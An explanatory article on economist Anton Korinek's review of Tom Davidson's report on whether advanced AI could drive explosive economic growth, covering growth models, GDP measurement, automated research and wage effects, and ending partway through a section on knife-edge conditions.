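# Anton Korinek's review of Tom Davidson's report on AI and explosive economic growth

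## Davidson's report and what Korinek was asked

In *Comments on GWP Growth*, the economist Anton Korinek reviews a draft of Tom Davidson's long report on artificial intelligence and economic growth. Davidson wrote the report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which published it in June 2021 as *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* Davidson asked whether AI could push the growth of the world economy, which has averaged about 3% a year since 1900, above 30% a year before 2100. He concluded that this was "plausible but far from certain", with a probability above 10%. Korinek agreed that growth might speed up a great deal, but he had doubts about what GDP counts and about projecting past growth patterns into the future.

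Korinek is a professor of economics at the University of Virginia. Cole (2026), in *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously*, reports that he spent his early career on financial crises and turned to the economics of AI in 2015. As of September 2026, he was also faculty co-director of the university's Economics of Transformative AI Initiative and head of research on transformative AI at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He took the Anthropic job while on leave from Virginia. Anthropic announced his hiring in March 2026, so the review predates that job by nearly five years or more.

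Davidson's degree is in physics and philosophy, which is one reason economists' opinions of the draft matter. He later worked at the UK government's AI Security Institute and is now a senior research fellow at Forethought, according to its staff page *Tom Davidson*.

### Why a grantmaker asked about growth

Open Philanthropy wanted to know how soon "transformative AI" might arrive, because the answer affected how it should divide its attention between the risks of advanced AI and its other causes. Davidson's colleague Ajeya Cotra had drafted a forecast that defined transformative AI as AI that drives the world economy to grow by roughly 20–30% a year. Cotra gave it about a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 and about 80% by 2100.

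Those odds are high for such a strange-sounding event, and the definition left them open to a simple objection. If economists had firm grounds for expecting growth of about 3% a year until 2100, then AI of this kind could not arrive before 2100, whatever computer scientists thought. Davidson checked whether such grounds exist and concluded that they do not, which is a weaker claim than predicting explosive growth.

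### The vocabulary of growth

Gross world product (GWP) is the value of all final goods and services produced in the world in a year. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the same measure for one country. Since the money people spend on goods and services becomes someone's income, GWP also equals world population times average income. It can double because the population doubles, because average income doubles, or because both grow by smaller amounts.

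Growth is exponential when its yearly rate stays the same, so an economy growing at 3% a year doubles about every 23 years. Growth is super-exponential when the rate keeps rising, for example from 1% to 2% to 3%, so that each doubling takes less time than the one before. "Explosive growth" is Davidson's term for growth in gross world product above 30% a year, which doubles the economy about every 2.6 years. Steady growth of 35% a year is explosive but not super-exponential, while growth whose rate rises slowly from 2% to 4% over a century is super-exponential but far from explosive.

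An economy growing 30% a year would become almost 14 times larger in ten years, a change that takes about 89 years at 3%. Davidson illustrated this with the mobile phone in a plain-language companion post, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021). The first commercial model went on sale in 1983 for about $10,000 and offered half an hour of talk time; by 2021 some 3.5 billion people used smartphones. At ten times the pace, that change would have taken about four years.

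Economists describe growth with models in which inputs such as workers, machines and technology combine to make output. An input is accumulable if its quantity rises when output rises. Machines are the clearest example, because people invest part of each year's output in building more of them. Land is not accumulable, because its quantity doesn't rise as the world gets richer.

A model is exogenous if its long-run growth comes from something the modeller takes as given, and endogenous if the model itself explains that growth. Most of the projections to 2100 that Davidson examined were exogenous. Their builders assumed that technology improves at a constant rate, close to its recent average, and often took population from United Nations forecasts. These assumptions rule out 30% growth from the start. Such models are sensible if the rest of this century resembles the last one, but they cannot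 be used to judge whether it will.

### The ideas loop

Davidson began with two historical records that suggest different futures for growth. Output per person in the richest countries has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, with no sign of speeding up. Over the past 10,000 years, though, the growth rate of gross world product (GWP) has risen greatly. In the data Davidson used, it first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. His colleague David Roodman had fitted a curve to this longer record, and the curve goes to infinity in 2047.

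Davidson questioned that date by asking what had made growth speed up and whether the same cause was still at work. His main explanation is a feedback loop in which new ideas raised output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. The companion post gives an invented example in which every 100 new ideas, such as better ways of farming, let the population double. A small early population might need 3,000 years to come up with the first 100 ideas. Twice as many people might need only 1,000 years for the next 100, and four times as many might need only 300 years for the 100 after that.

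The loop is powerful because ideas are what economists call non-rival, meaning that one factory's use of a design does not stop another factory from using it. If the number of factories and workers doubles while technology stays the same, output doubles, because everything now happens twice. If the level of technology doubles as well, each factory also makes more than before, so total output more than doubles. When technology, machines and people all increase with output, there are therefore increasing returns to accumulable inputs, and growth tends to accelerate unless the difficulty of finding new ideas rises very steeply.

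Around 1880, people in the richer countries began to have fewer children as they grew wealthier, a change known as the demographic transition. Extra output still made people richer and better educated, but it no longer led to more people, which broke the loop. Growth in the leading economies stopped accelerating soon afterwards, as one would expect if the loop had been driving the acceleration. Davidson thinks growth has held steady since then because the number of researchers kept rising, offsetting the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

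If AI systems could replace human workers in both production and research, people could spend part of the economy's output on building more of them. Labour would be accumulable again, and the loop would run from ideas to output to AI systems and back to ideas. Davidson's rough threshold for AI this capable is a "virtual worker" that could do anything a top-quality human could do while working remotely. He expected such AI to lead quickly to the necessary robotics.

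The historical half of this argument has some support. The economist Michael Kremer compared five regions that were cut off from one another 10,000 years ago and found that their ranking by technology in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by initial population. But five regions is a small sample, and Davidson allows that other factors, such as a better supply of plants and animals to domesticate, may explain part of the ranking. The ancient data are also too poor to establish that growth accelerated at all between 5000 BCE and 1500. And Davidson acknowledges that most papers on very long-run growth favour a different account, in which a one-off structural change around the industrial revolution raised the growth rate. He concludes that the loop was probably an important part of the explanation but not all of it.

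Davidson also argues that standard models of growth since 1900 typically produce explosive growth if capital (machines, computers and, here, AI) is assumed to replace labour very effectively. He adds that even someone who trusts none of these models should not rule out growth speeding up greatly again, because it has done so in the past for reasons nobody fully understands.

### More than 10%, or about 30%

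Davidson put the chance that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time at more than 30%, and the chance that explosive growth follows if it does at more than one third. Multiplying these two lower bounds gives his headline probability of more than 10%.

The same report also gives Davidson's central estimate of about 30%, which he derives in Appendix G from less cautious numbers.

| Step | Lower bound | Central estimate |
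|---|---|---|
| Advanced enough AI arrives in time | above 30% | about 45% (by 2080) |
| Explosive growth follows, given that AI | above one third | about 60% |
| Explosive growth happens without that AI | left out | 2% |
| Explosive growth by 2100 | above 10% | about 30% |

The 45% is a weighted average of three forecasts and rests mostly on Cotra's framework. The 60% is an 80% chance that AI able to replace workers would tend to cause explosive growth, multiplied by a 75% chance that no unforeseen bottleneck prevents it. A bottleneck is a task or good that improves slowly and so holds back the whole economy, even if everything else improves fast. Davidson admits he did very little research on bottlenecks, and says that if he had picked the 60% directly, he would have chosen something nearer 75%. Without rounding, the central numbers give about 28%. The companion post, published eight days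 before the report, gives about 25%.

Appendix G also uses a slightly different criterion, requiring growth in GWP per person to stay above 30% for more than ten years.

Davidson does not claim that his estimate is precise. He writes that on another day it might have been as low as 15% or as high as 60%, but he considers the claim that it exceeds 10% robust. He gave a higher probability, about 40%, to growth slowing down this century.

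Even the 10% put him far from mainstream opinion. In the most thorough expert survey he could find, every respondent was at least 90% confident that output per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average up to 2100. The organisers had not asked about explosive growth or mentioned advanced AI, so we can't tell from the survey what economists would say after hearing Davidson's case. He listed this as a question for further research.

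### The reviews, and Korinek's in particular

According to the companion post, Open Philanthropy elicited reviews of drafts of Davidson's report. Appendix H of the report links to eight of these reviews, all from reviewers who agreed to publication. It notes that Ben Jones, Dietrich Vollrath, Paul Gaggl and Leopold Aschenbrenner read the final version, but has no such note for Korinek, Jakub Growiec, Philip Trammell or Ben Garfinkel. Davidson warns in the appendix that he updated the report significantly after some of the reviews.

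Davidson's report draws on work by several of these reviewers. Korinek and Trammell had together drafted a survey of the research on AI and growth, which Davidson names among the works he studied most closely, and he also relies on a mathematical proof by Growiec. This makes them well qualified to spot mistakes, but less detached than reviewers picked at random from the profession.

Korinek's review is undated, but Davidson says in his opening note that he changed the report substantially after receiving it, so the review was written before June 2021. The review begins with four comments, numbered 0 to 3. Comment 0 is a preamble in which Korinek calls the draft inspiring and says its greatest contribution may be to make readers think explicitly about such questions. The others deal with what GWP measures, the risk of extrapolating from large-scale economic patterns that nobody fully understands,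 and what makes growth endogenous.

Korinek then answers a list of questions from Open Philanthropy. It asked whether it made sense to frame the inquiry around 30% growth by 2100, and whether the draft had missed any important considerations. It also asked about knife-edge conditions, which require a parameter to have one exact value, because any other value would completely change the model's long-run behaviour. Davidson had argued that models of steady exponential growth usually depend on such conditions, and treated this as a reason to doubt that growth will stay exponential. Open Philanthropy also asked how seriously to take the models that extrapolate the long acceleration of growth, and whether to trust their forecasts only if labour becomes accumulable again. Finally, it asked whether Davidson should publish the report. Korinek thought it would be "a useful contribution to the debate",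 once it had some further generalisations and qualifications.

Open Philanthropy did not ask Korinek for a probability of explosive growth, and he did not give one. He says he "did not go through the entire report in detail". His comments are best read as an expert's response to the report's framing and main argument, not as a check of the appendices, where Davidson works out most of his models and all of his central estimates.

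Davidson added three more notes in the body of the review, each recording a change to the report. He had sharpened the distinction between exogenous and endogenous growth, and made it clear that every growth model in the report might leave out something essential. The remaining change, the deepest of the three, concerned the draft's focus on capital and labour, and especially on whether labour was growing. Korinek preferred to ask about returns to all the inputs that can accumulate. Davidson liked this framing and edited the report to use it, so any agreement between the published text and Korinek on this point is partly a result of his review.

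## When growth keeps speeding up, and when it reaches 30%

In his most technical comment, Korinek sorts economies by how much their output grows when all accumulable inputs double at once. Output may increase less than twofold, exactly twofold or more than twofold, which economists call decreasing, constant and increasing returns. Each case produces a different kind of long-run growth.

The standard model with decreasing returns is Robert Solow's, in which machines accumulate but the number of workers and the level of technology do not depend on output. Each extra machine adds less output than the one before. In a typical version, doubling the machines raises output by only about 26%, while the cost of replacing worn-out machines doubles. Eventually all investment goes to replacing worn-out machines, and growth stops. Growth continues only if the modeller assumes that the population grows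 or technology improves for reasons outside the model.

With constant returns, growth can sustain itself. The simplest case is the AK model, Y = AK, in which output (Y) is the stock of capital (K) times a fixed number (A). Capital here usually includes knowledge and skills as well as machines. Doubling capital doubles both output and the amount of capital that wears out, so the economy can grow at the same rate indefinitely.

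With increasing returns, growth becomes super-exponential. Korinek's two examples are an economy that accumulates knowledge and capital together and one that accumulates knowledge and people together. The second is the ideas loop that Davidson thinks drove growth before 1880.

Korinek adds that growth can also be super-exponential in an AK model where the population grows for reasons outside the model. If extra people make each machine more productive, A rises with the population, and the growth rate rises with A. Growth can therefore accelerate without increasing returns to accumulable inputs. Korinek omits this exception when he restates his condition later in the review.

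### Why Korinek dropped the focus on labour

Davidson's draft advised readers to trust forecasts from the models of long-run acceleration only if labour once again grew with output. Korinek wanted to ask instead which inputs matter for production, which of them can accumulate, and what their combined returns are. The answers may change over time. Labour hardly accumulates today, but it may become less important to production while capital, which accumulates easily, becomes more so.

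That possibility is hard to fit into a condition about labour. A data centre full of AI systems is capital in any company's accounts, so it meets the draft's condition only if it is called labour, which Korinek thought might be a "tenuous interpretation". Under his wording the label doesn't matter, because the data centre is an accumulable input either way.

Davidson adopted this wording in his published summary. He writes there that growth accelerated for so long because there were increasing returns to labour, capital and technology together, and that the acceleration ended because there were no increasing returns to capital and technology alone. Rapid enough automation would create those returns, because capital could then do the work that people do now.

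### How long acceleration takes

Korinek's condition tells us whether growth keeps speeding up. It does not tell us when growth reaches 30% a year, and he gave no condition for that. A simple equation, which is not from his review, shows how far apart the two questions are. Let X stand for all accumulable inputs, treated as a single stock that grows according to

dX/dt = sX^γ

Here s reflects how much the economy reinvests, and γ (gamma) measures returns: below 1 they are decreasing, at 1 constant, and above 1 increasing. Dividing by X gives the growth rate, g = sX^(γ−1). When γ is above 1, g rises as X rises, and its reciprocal, 1/g, falls by γ − 1 every year. Over T years, then,

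1/g(0) − 1/g(T) = (γ − 1)T

If growth rises from 3% to 30%, the left side is 33.3 − 3.3 = 30, so the rise takes 30/(γ − 1) years.

| γ | Years for growth in X to go from 3% to 30% | Rise in X over that time | Years until the equation gives infinite growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 300 | ten-billionfold | 333 |
| 1.5 | 60 | hundredfold | 67 |
| 2 | 30 | tenfold | 33 |

These figures are for the growth of X. Output grows γ times as fast as X, so an economy whose output starts out growing at 3% a year takes longer to reach 30%. It takes 90 years if γ = 1.5 and 330 years if γ = 1.1. Both economies have increasing returns, but neither would reach 30% growth by 2100 if it started in 2021.

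The last column of the table is physically impossible. Korinek did not think growth could accelerate forever, but he considered it a serious possibility that it would accelerate for long enough to matter to people alive at the time. He mentioned that energy might limit advanced AI even in the short term. Such limits could also keep growth from reaching 30%. At γ = 1.5, if an economy hit a hard limit after growing fiftyfold, its growth would have sped up for decades without reaching 30%.

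### Steady growth at 30%

An economy can also grow at 30% a year without its growth rate continuing to rise. In the AK model, capital grows at g = sA − δ, where s is now the share of output that people invest and δ is the share of capital that wears out each year. Suppose people invest 25% of output and 5% of capital wears out. Today's capital stock is worth roughly three years of output, so A is about 0.33 and growth is about 3.3%. Growth of 30% needs A = 1.4, which means capital would have to produce output equal to its own value in under nine months instead of three years. The economy could then keep growing at 30% with no further increase in A.

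If A rose only because the population grew by 1% a year, as in Korinek's additional case, A would take about 145 years to rise from 0.33 to 1.4. AI and robots that were cheap to build and could do most work might raise A to that level far sooner.

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu show in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) that explosive growth could emerge in exogenous growth models even without increasing returns to scale, provided AI can flexibly replace human labour. Increasing returns are therefore not necessary for 30% growth by 2100, nor do they guarantee it. Korinek agrees that growth might keep speeding up, but this does not mean he endorses Davidson's odds.

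### Automating production and automating research

Korinek's research has since made the condition much more precise. In their survey *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised September 2025), Trammell and Korinek treat the automation of production separately from the automation of research.

Machines and workers are complements in production today, so a factory with twice the machines and the same staff makes much less than twice as much. If AI let machines replace workers closely enough, this limit would disappear and the economy would behave like the AK model, with A as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. Growth would be fast but steady while A stayed fixed, and super-exponential if A kept rising. In the authors' illustration, the number of robots doubles in one year and triples in the next. This is close to Korinek's case of an AK model with a growing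 population, except that the external driver is better technology instead of population growth.

Trammell and Korinek also consider an economy that needs some input in fixed supply, which they call land. If land receives 5% of income and machines can do all the work, long-run growth is 20 times the rate at which technology improves, compared with about 1.5 times when capital's share is a third. At 20 times, technology that improved by 1.5% a year would support steady growth of 30%. The accumulable inputs have slightly decreasing returns here, which makes this an even clearer case of explosive growth that does not meet Korinek's condition.

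Research is harder to judge, because new ideas may get harder to find. In the model the authors use, technology grows at a rate proportional to R^λ/A^β, where R is the number of researchers and A now stands for the level of technology. A high β (beta) means ideas quickly get harder to find, and a low λ (lambda) means extra researchers mostly get in one another's way. When machines replace researchers but factories still need people, growth accelerates only if λ is greater than β.

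Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that λ is only about a third of β for the economy as a whole, which is far too low. But the same kind of estimate gives a ratio of about 5 for semiconductors, and other work puts it above 1 for software. Trammell and Korinek treat these higher figures with caution because chip and software research may have benefited from advances elsewhere.

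Even where automated research cannot sustain acceleration, it could produce a burst of rapid growth. They calculate that if AI software were as efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers. That is roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The total capacity of Nvidia chips in existence has been doubling about every ten months.

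When machines do part of the work in both production and research, technology and output accelerate if

ξ/(1 − α) > β

Here α (alpha) is the weight of capital in production and ξ (xi) is its weight in research. Dividing by 1 − α accounts for a loop in which better technology raises output, some of the extra output becomes capital, and that capital raises output again. If machines do all research, so that ξ equals λ, and Bloom's ratio is one third, capital's weight in production must exceed two thirds for the condition to hold, about double its present share. If machines could also do all production, the condition would hold however quickly ideas got harder to find.

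In his review, Korinek asked only whether returns to accumulable inputs were increasing. The survey shows which numbers determine whether they are, and how more automation in production can make up for poor returns in research.

### What happens to wages along the way

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, study the path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can perform every task humans can. They break work into very small tasks and assume that machines can do every task below a level of complexity that rises over time. The tasks are complements, so slow progress on one holds back the rest.

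Workers keep their advantage over machines as long as they are scarce in the tasks that only people can do. This advantage can end before machines can do every task. In an economy with equal amounts of capital and labour, it ends when half of all tasks are automatable; with ten times as much capital as labour, the threshold is about 91%. Beyond that point, an extra worker is worth no more than an extra unit of capital, and wages fall to the return on capital. How soon this happens depends on how fast automation makes workers less scarce and how fast saving and investment make them scarcer again.

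Korinek and Suh simulated several versions of the race:

- In the business-as-usual version, machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks each year. Output grows by about 2% a year, and wages rise with it.
- If machines can do everything within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before full automation. If it takes only five years, they collapse after about three. Growth eventually settles at 18% a year in both cases.
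- If a burst of automation leaves a long tail of human tasks, wages collapse at first but start to recover around the ninth year, once enough capital has built up.

Full automation in these simulations therefore meets neither standard that Davidson and Korinek discussed. Growth of 18% a year is not explosive, and because it is steady, it is not super-exponential. Even the 18% depends on a strong assumption about saving, since the parameters Korinek and Suh chose lead people to invest 56% of output. If people invested 25%, the same economy would grow by only 2.5% a year.

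The authors then add a research sector. Once enough tasks in production and research are automated, technology and output grow super-exponentially and, in the equations, become infinite in finite time. When the authors instead add a fixed supply of minerals to the basic model, growth ends in stagnation with low wages. The review had raised the possibility of falling living standards but contained no model of how wages would change as automation spread.

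### A threshold for automated AI research

Five years after Davidson published his report, he and Korinek wrote *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* with two other authors (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026). The paper extends the condition to an economy with several research sectors that help one another. Better chips, for example, speed up research on software. Korinek did the work while at Virginia.

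They describe two feedback loops. In the technological loop, advances in one research sector make research in the others more productive. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes "explosive", meaning super-exponential, if the two loops together are stronger than the diminishing returns to ideas. The paper's thresholds are therefore for growth that keeps speeding up, not for growth that reaches Davidson's earlier mark of 30%.

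In their column *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues explain that if AI automated 13% of tasks in every sector, that would be enough for super-exponential growth, while 8% would double the economy's steady growth rate. Automating a task in hardware research counts for several times as much as automating one in the production of final goods, because ideas for better chips have been slow to run out. That is probably also why the 13% threshold is so much lower than the two thirds implied by Bloom's average for the whole economy.

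The low threshold depends on the authors' assumption that plentiful AI work can make up for slow progress in the tasks left to people, which rules out serious bottlenecks. With bottlenecks, each additional AI worker would add less than the one before, and growth would gradually slow unless AI kept taking over new tasks fast enough. The authors find that sufficiently fast automation can offset this effect, but 13% alone is then no longer a reliable guide.

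Crossing the threshold might also change little for a long time. An economy just past it, like the one with γ = 1.1 in the table above, could take many decades to reach the extreme growth that the equations eventually produce. But in another simulation, where AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks elsewhere, output becomes infinite within six years. This simulation also leaves out bottlenecks, so it is better read as a sign of how strong the loops could be than as a forecast.

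### Watching the condition

Korinek agreed that economists could not use past growth to predict when transformative AI would arrive, because its arrival would change how the economy grows. He suggested that they instead track whether the economy was getting closer to increasing returns to accumulable inputs. When he wrote the review, he saw no clear sign in the data that technology was steadily becoming a better substitute for labour.

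In their 2025 revision, Trammell and Korinek still found little sign of an approaching growth explosion. Machines and workers remained complements, growth was not rising, and the supply chains for robots and computers showed little evidence of one. But they warned against taking much comfort from this, because if the change starts with automated research, it could be nearly complete before it shows up in ordinary economic statistics.

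Evidence from inside AI research is therefore more useful, and by 2026 some of it pointed towards the condition being met. In their April column, Davidson and colleagues reported that AI labs were increasingly using AI to speed up their own research, and that Anthropic and OpenAI had said they planned to use their models to develop the next ones. They also cited estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, and that the computing power needed to train a model to a given standard has fallen by about two thirds a year since 2012. These trends show that important inputs are accumulating very fast, but people did much of the research behind them, so they do not measure how much of that research AI can now do. They also do not establish whether returns are increasing once the wider economy is included. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*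 (2026), which appeared in September, still leaves for future work an empirical estimate of its own acceleration condition that includes economic feedback.

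## What GDP would miss, and how far growth laws can be trusted

Growth models treat output as a single quantity. Korinek's first reaction to Davidson's draft was to ask, "Growth in what?"

GDP measures final goods and services. Some of these are things people consume, such as food and haircuts. Others are capital goods, such as server farms, which last for years and help produce what people consume. Statisticians leave out intermediate goods, which firms use up in making something else, because the price of the final product already includes them, as the price of a loaf of bread includes the flour.

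Korinek asked Davidson to imagine being a highly intelligent AI system running in the cloud. The server farm counts toward GDP as a capital good, but most of what the system uses day to day, such as energy and server maintenance, consists of intermediate inputs. If a company buys $100 of electricity to run the system, and the system writes a novel that readers buy for a total of $150, GDP rises by $150. If the system uses the same electricity for its own purposes and sells nothing, GDP doesn't rise.

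For this reason, Korinek thought AI could take off while human-centred GDP stayed nearly flat. He called this "one of the central scenarios for me personally". Real human GDP might even fall if AI systems drove up the price of energy and other scarce resources that people also need. In his view, Davidson's 30% threshold covered an important part of what transformative AI might do, but not the possibility that it would arrive without a large rise in GWP, or with falling living standards. A growth-based definition of transformative AI would miss such a system, which is a practical problem for a grantmaker worried about AI risk.

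### The two islands

Korinek illustrated the scenario with two trading islands. Humans live on one and sell simple goods such as oil, with technology that barely improves. AIs live on the other and sell remarkable services, with technology that doubles every year. The humans enjoy these services but spend only a small part of their income on them, and they pay more for energy every year. Their GDP grows modestly, while GDP as the AIs measure it almost doubles every year. Korinek thought this could go on indefinitely.

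He gave no figure for the humans' spending on AI services, but the result depends heavily on it. As an illustration, suppose that the quantity of AI services people consume doubles every year, the quantity of everything else grows by 1%, and AI services keep a constant share s of spending. Each year, human consumption is then multiplied by

2^s × 1.01^(1−s)

| Share of spending on AI services | Yearly growth in human consumption |
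|---|---|
| 1% | 1.7% |
| 3% | 3.1% |
| 5% | 4.5% |
| 10% | 8.1% |
| 20% | 15.8% |
| 37% | 30% |

A share of 5% gives faster growth than the world economy has today, so "modest" growth requires either a smaller share or a large loss from higher energy prices. Growth of 30% would require a share of about 37%.

The share would probably not stay constant. If people kept finding new uses for AI services, it could rise and raise growth towards 30%. If they soon had all they wanted, it would shrink as prices fell, and growth would drop back towards 1%. Agriculture's share shrank in this way. Jones notes in *Comments on "Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?"* that it has fallen from about half of GDP to a couple of per cent, because farmers became so productive that food became cheap.

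Since the humans sell oil, a higher oil price should make them richer as a group, but people who buy energy and own no oil would lose. Whether AI lowers living standards therefore depends partly on who owns the scarce resources, which Korinek had already studied.

### Humans and machines on equal terms

Korinek referred Davidson to his own working paper, "The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents", for a fuller argument. These agents are machines or programs that pursue goals with some independence. Korinek had been presenting the idea in talks since 2018.

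Economists usually treat people as agents who consume, and machines as objects in which people invest. Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, describes both in the same way. Each absorbs resources to maintain, improve or multiply itself, and each supplies work. Total output must cover what both absorb:

X_h + X_m = F(A_h L_h, A_m L_m, T)

Here X is the amount that humans (h) or machines (m) absorb, L is the work they supply, and A is their productivity. T is something in fixed supply, such as land or energy. In this model, human consumption is no longer the economy's purpose, and machines could in principle produce entirely for other machines.

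In the model, the two islands would also measure growth differently because the things people buy take more human labour to make than the things machines need, so the price of the machines' basket falls faster. Suppose total spending rises by 5% in a year, while the human basket becomes 3% more expensive and the machine basket 20% cheaper. The economy has then grown by about 2% when adjusted for human prices and 31% when adjusted for machine prices.

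Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, asks what happens to people if machines keep getting more productive. An unproductive machine competes with people for resources. A productive one makes more than it needs for its own upkeep, and the surplus can support people if they own the land and energy. In the long run, though, the value of human work and the number of people both fall towards zero unless at least one of these conditions holds:

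- People keep all the income from the scarce resources.
- Machines have no use for the scarce resources that people need.
- Machines need something that only human labour can help to make.

This outcome is much worse for humans than the one in the two-islands example, where they keep their oil and go on trading. But the result concerns the very long run, in a model where population rises and falls with income, as in Malthus's theory, so it does not show that people would be poorer by 2100.

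Korinek has since treated the question of ownership as one about taxes. *Public finance in the age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) describes two possible stages. In the first, machines do most of the work but people still do most of the consuming, so governments can rely on consumption taxes. In the second, independent AI systems also use a growing share of resources for purposes other than human consumption, so governments have to tax the systems' capital directly.

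In their simplest model of the second stage, people live entirely on this tax. The best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly put at about 4% a year. Human consumption is then a constant fraction of AI capital, so both grow at the same rate. If AI capital grew by 20% a year before tax, a 4% tax would leave both growing by about 15%. The model therefore allows an AI boom without human stagnation, but only because a government can tax AI capital.

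### Would GDP really miss an AI boom?

In *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)* (2019), Korinek tried to divide the 2018 US economy between people and machines. He classed household consumption (68% of GDP) as human, private investment (18%) as machine, and government spending (17%) as shared. The total exceeds 100% because the United States imports more than it exports. He added that the figures severely understated what artificially intelligent agents absorb, since firms record most of it as intermediate spending.

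The 18% is also too broad because private investment includes houses and office buildings. Spending on AI itself was far smaller. Darden School of Business' *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents* reports that technology companies spent $20 billion on server farms in 2018, or about 0.1% of US GDP. The article also reports Korinek's estimate that the AI economy had grown at double-digit rates over the previous decade while the human economy had almost stagnated. A sector that small could grow quickly for years without much effect on total GDP. But the estimate depends on what counts as part of the AI economy. The article treats companies such as Google and Facebook as the clearest examples of artificial agents, although their servers do a lot of work for people.

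Once AI is no longer a small part of the economy, investment in it makes the stagnation scenario much less plausible. Suppose that chips and data centres for AI make up 2% of output. If investment in them doubles every year at constant prices and everything else grows by 2%, the whole economy grows by 4% in the first year, 9% in the third and 38% in the sixth. This investment would add less to the GDP of a country that imports its chips, but gross world product counts the chips wherever they are made.

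Korinek defines a capital good partly by its purpose, which is to help produce consumption goods for people. Statisticians do not apply that test, so they would record a data centre as investment even if the AI inside it did nothing for anyone. US statisticians have also counted research and development as investment since 2013, so part of the cost of developing new models can enter GDP.

Measured GDP could stagnate during an AI take-off only if AI systems grew mainly by using more intermediate goods or by getting more from existing chips through better software, and if they sold little of their output to people. Even heavy electricity use would be hard to keep out of GDP for long, because it would eventually require new power stations, which are capital goods.

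Korinek's scenario is therefore more convincing as a claim about human consumption than as a forecast of published GDP. In the example above, AI investment makes up more than half of output by the sixth year, and GWP would pass Davidson's threshold even though everything else had grown by only 2% a year.

Another argument for falling GDP also depends on investment. Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, asks what happens if automation moves income from workers, who spend most of it, to owners, who already have nearly all they want. In one example, workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar and owners spend 20. When labour's share of income falls from 60% to 5%, weak demand cuts GDP by nearly half, even though the economy could produce far more.

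That example leaves out investment. When Imas adds it, GDP holds up if owners invest more than half of output, which Imas considers unrealistic without many new profitable opportunities. Building AI systems might provide those opportunities. Imas concludes that AI will probably not shrink the economy, partly because people keep finding new things to want and governments would respond. Korinek goes further and calls it a fallacy that an economy needs people to provide demand. In his stagnation scenario the machines stay busy serving themselves, whereas in Imas's they sit idle because nobody pays to run them.

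Davidson later used Korinek's distinction in his published exchange with Jones, and credited it to Korinek's review. Jones thought a decade of 30% growth was more plausible than a century of it, because a century would make people 250 billion times richer. Davidson agreed that 30% growth in income per person becomes less plausible the longer it is supposed to last. But he wanted to separate human GDP from an "AI GDP" that could include what AIs and robots consume, and he thought AI GDP could plausibly grow at 30% for longer. This does not support a forecast about GWP, however, since growth that appears only in AI GDP would not meet the report's definition of explosive growth.

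### Growth laws and giant animals

Korinek also questioned how far to trust the growth models. They are broad generalisations about economies that emerge from the decisions of billions of people. Economists do not fully understand why these generalisations have held, so they cannot know how long the pattern will last. Even the roughly exponential growth of the past two centuries might be a coincidence.

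He compared economic growth with the size of living things. Organisms remained single cells for billions of years. Then multicellular life appeared, sizes rose suddenly, and eventually there were dinosaurs. Anyone who extended that accelerating curve would expect infinitely large animals by now, or at least animals tall enough to reach the moon.

The comparison is a good reason to be wary of relying on a fitted curve, such as David Roodman's, which reaches infinity in 2047. Davidson notes that models of this kind typically imply growth of about 7% a year today, roughly twice the actual rate. When he adjusted for this, the predicted date of explosive growth was about 40 years later.

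The objection is less effective against the ideas loop, because Davidson explains why growth should accelerate and what stopped the acceleration. Someone who understood how bones carry weight could have predicted that animals would not grow tall enough to reach the moon, and an economist who understands the causes of growth might likewise know when a trend will fail. But economists can test such explanations against only one long economic history, and much of the early data is poor.

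Korinek suggested that several unrelated processes, rather than a single cause, might have raised growth at different times and by chance produced what looks like one smooth curve. He would put some weight on exponential growth continuing, some on super-exponential growth, and "significant weight" on neither pattern holding in future. Davidson replied that he agreed. Appendix D of his report describes almost the same position, which he calls the "ignorance story", though he puts more weight on the ideas loop.

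### The Industrial Revolution as a break

Korinek preferred to explain the change at the start of the Industrial Revolution as a structural break, meaning that the relationships governing the economy changed.

The historical data cannot settle whether he is right. Growth seems to have risen throughout the period from 1500 to 1900, which fits either a smooth acceleration or a single break that took centuries. Roodman's model, which assumes smooth acceleration, underpredicted how fast growth rose around the Industrial Revolution, and this is evidence for a break.

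Open Philanthropy had asked Korinek about the end of super-exponential growth around the time of the demographic transition. His answer about the earlier Industrial Revolution does not explain why growth later stopped accelerating, so it does little to challenge that part of Davidson's account.

Believing in structural breaks does not imply that growth will stay low, either. The economist Robin Hanson described history as a series of exponential periods, with one break when farming arrived and another around the Industrial Revolution. He used this pattern to tentatively predict another break by 2100, after which the economy would double every two weeks or less. Davidson thinks there have been too few breaks to predict the next one well, but he also argues that anyone who rules out another must explain why breaks happened before and will not happen again.

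Korinek thought past growth could not be used to predict when AI would make labour accumulable, because that change would itself be a structural break. He had seen no clear sign that such a break was near. Davidson reports a similar finding by the economist William Nordhaus, who applied seven tests to US data. Five suggested that the economy was not moving towards explosive growth, and two suggested that it might get there around 2100. These results made Davidson less inclined to expect explosive growth by 2040 but hardly changed his view of the period after 2050.

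### Knife-edge conditions

Growiec had proved that a wide class of endogenous growth models produce steady exponential growth only under a knife-edge condition, which requires parameters to have exact values. Davidson saw no particular reason to expect those values, which was part of why he doubted steady exponential growth.

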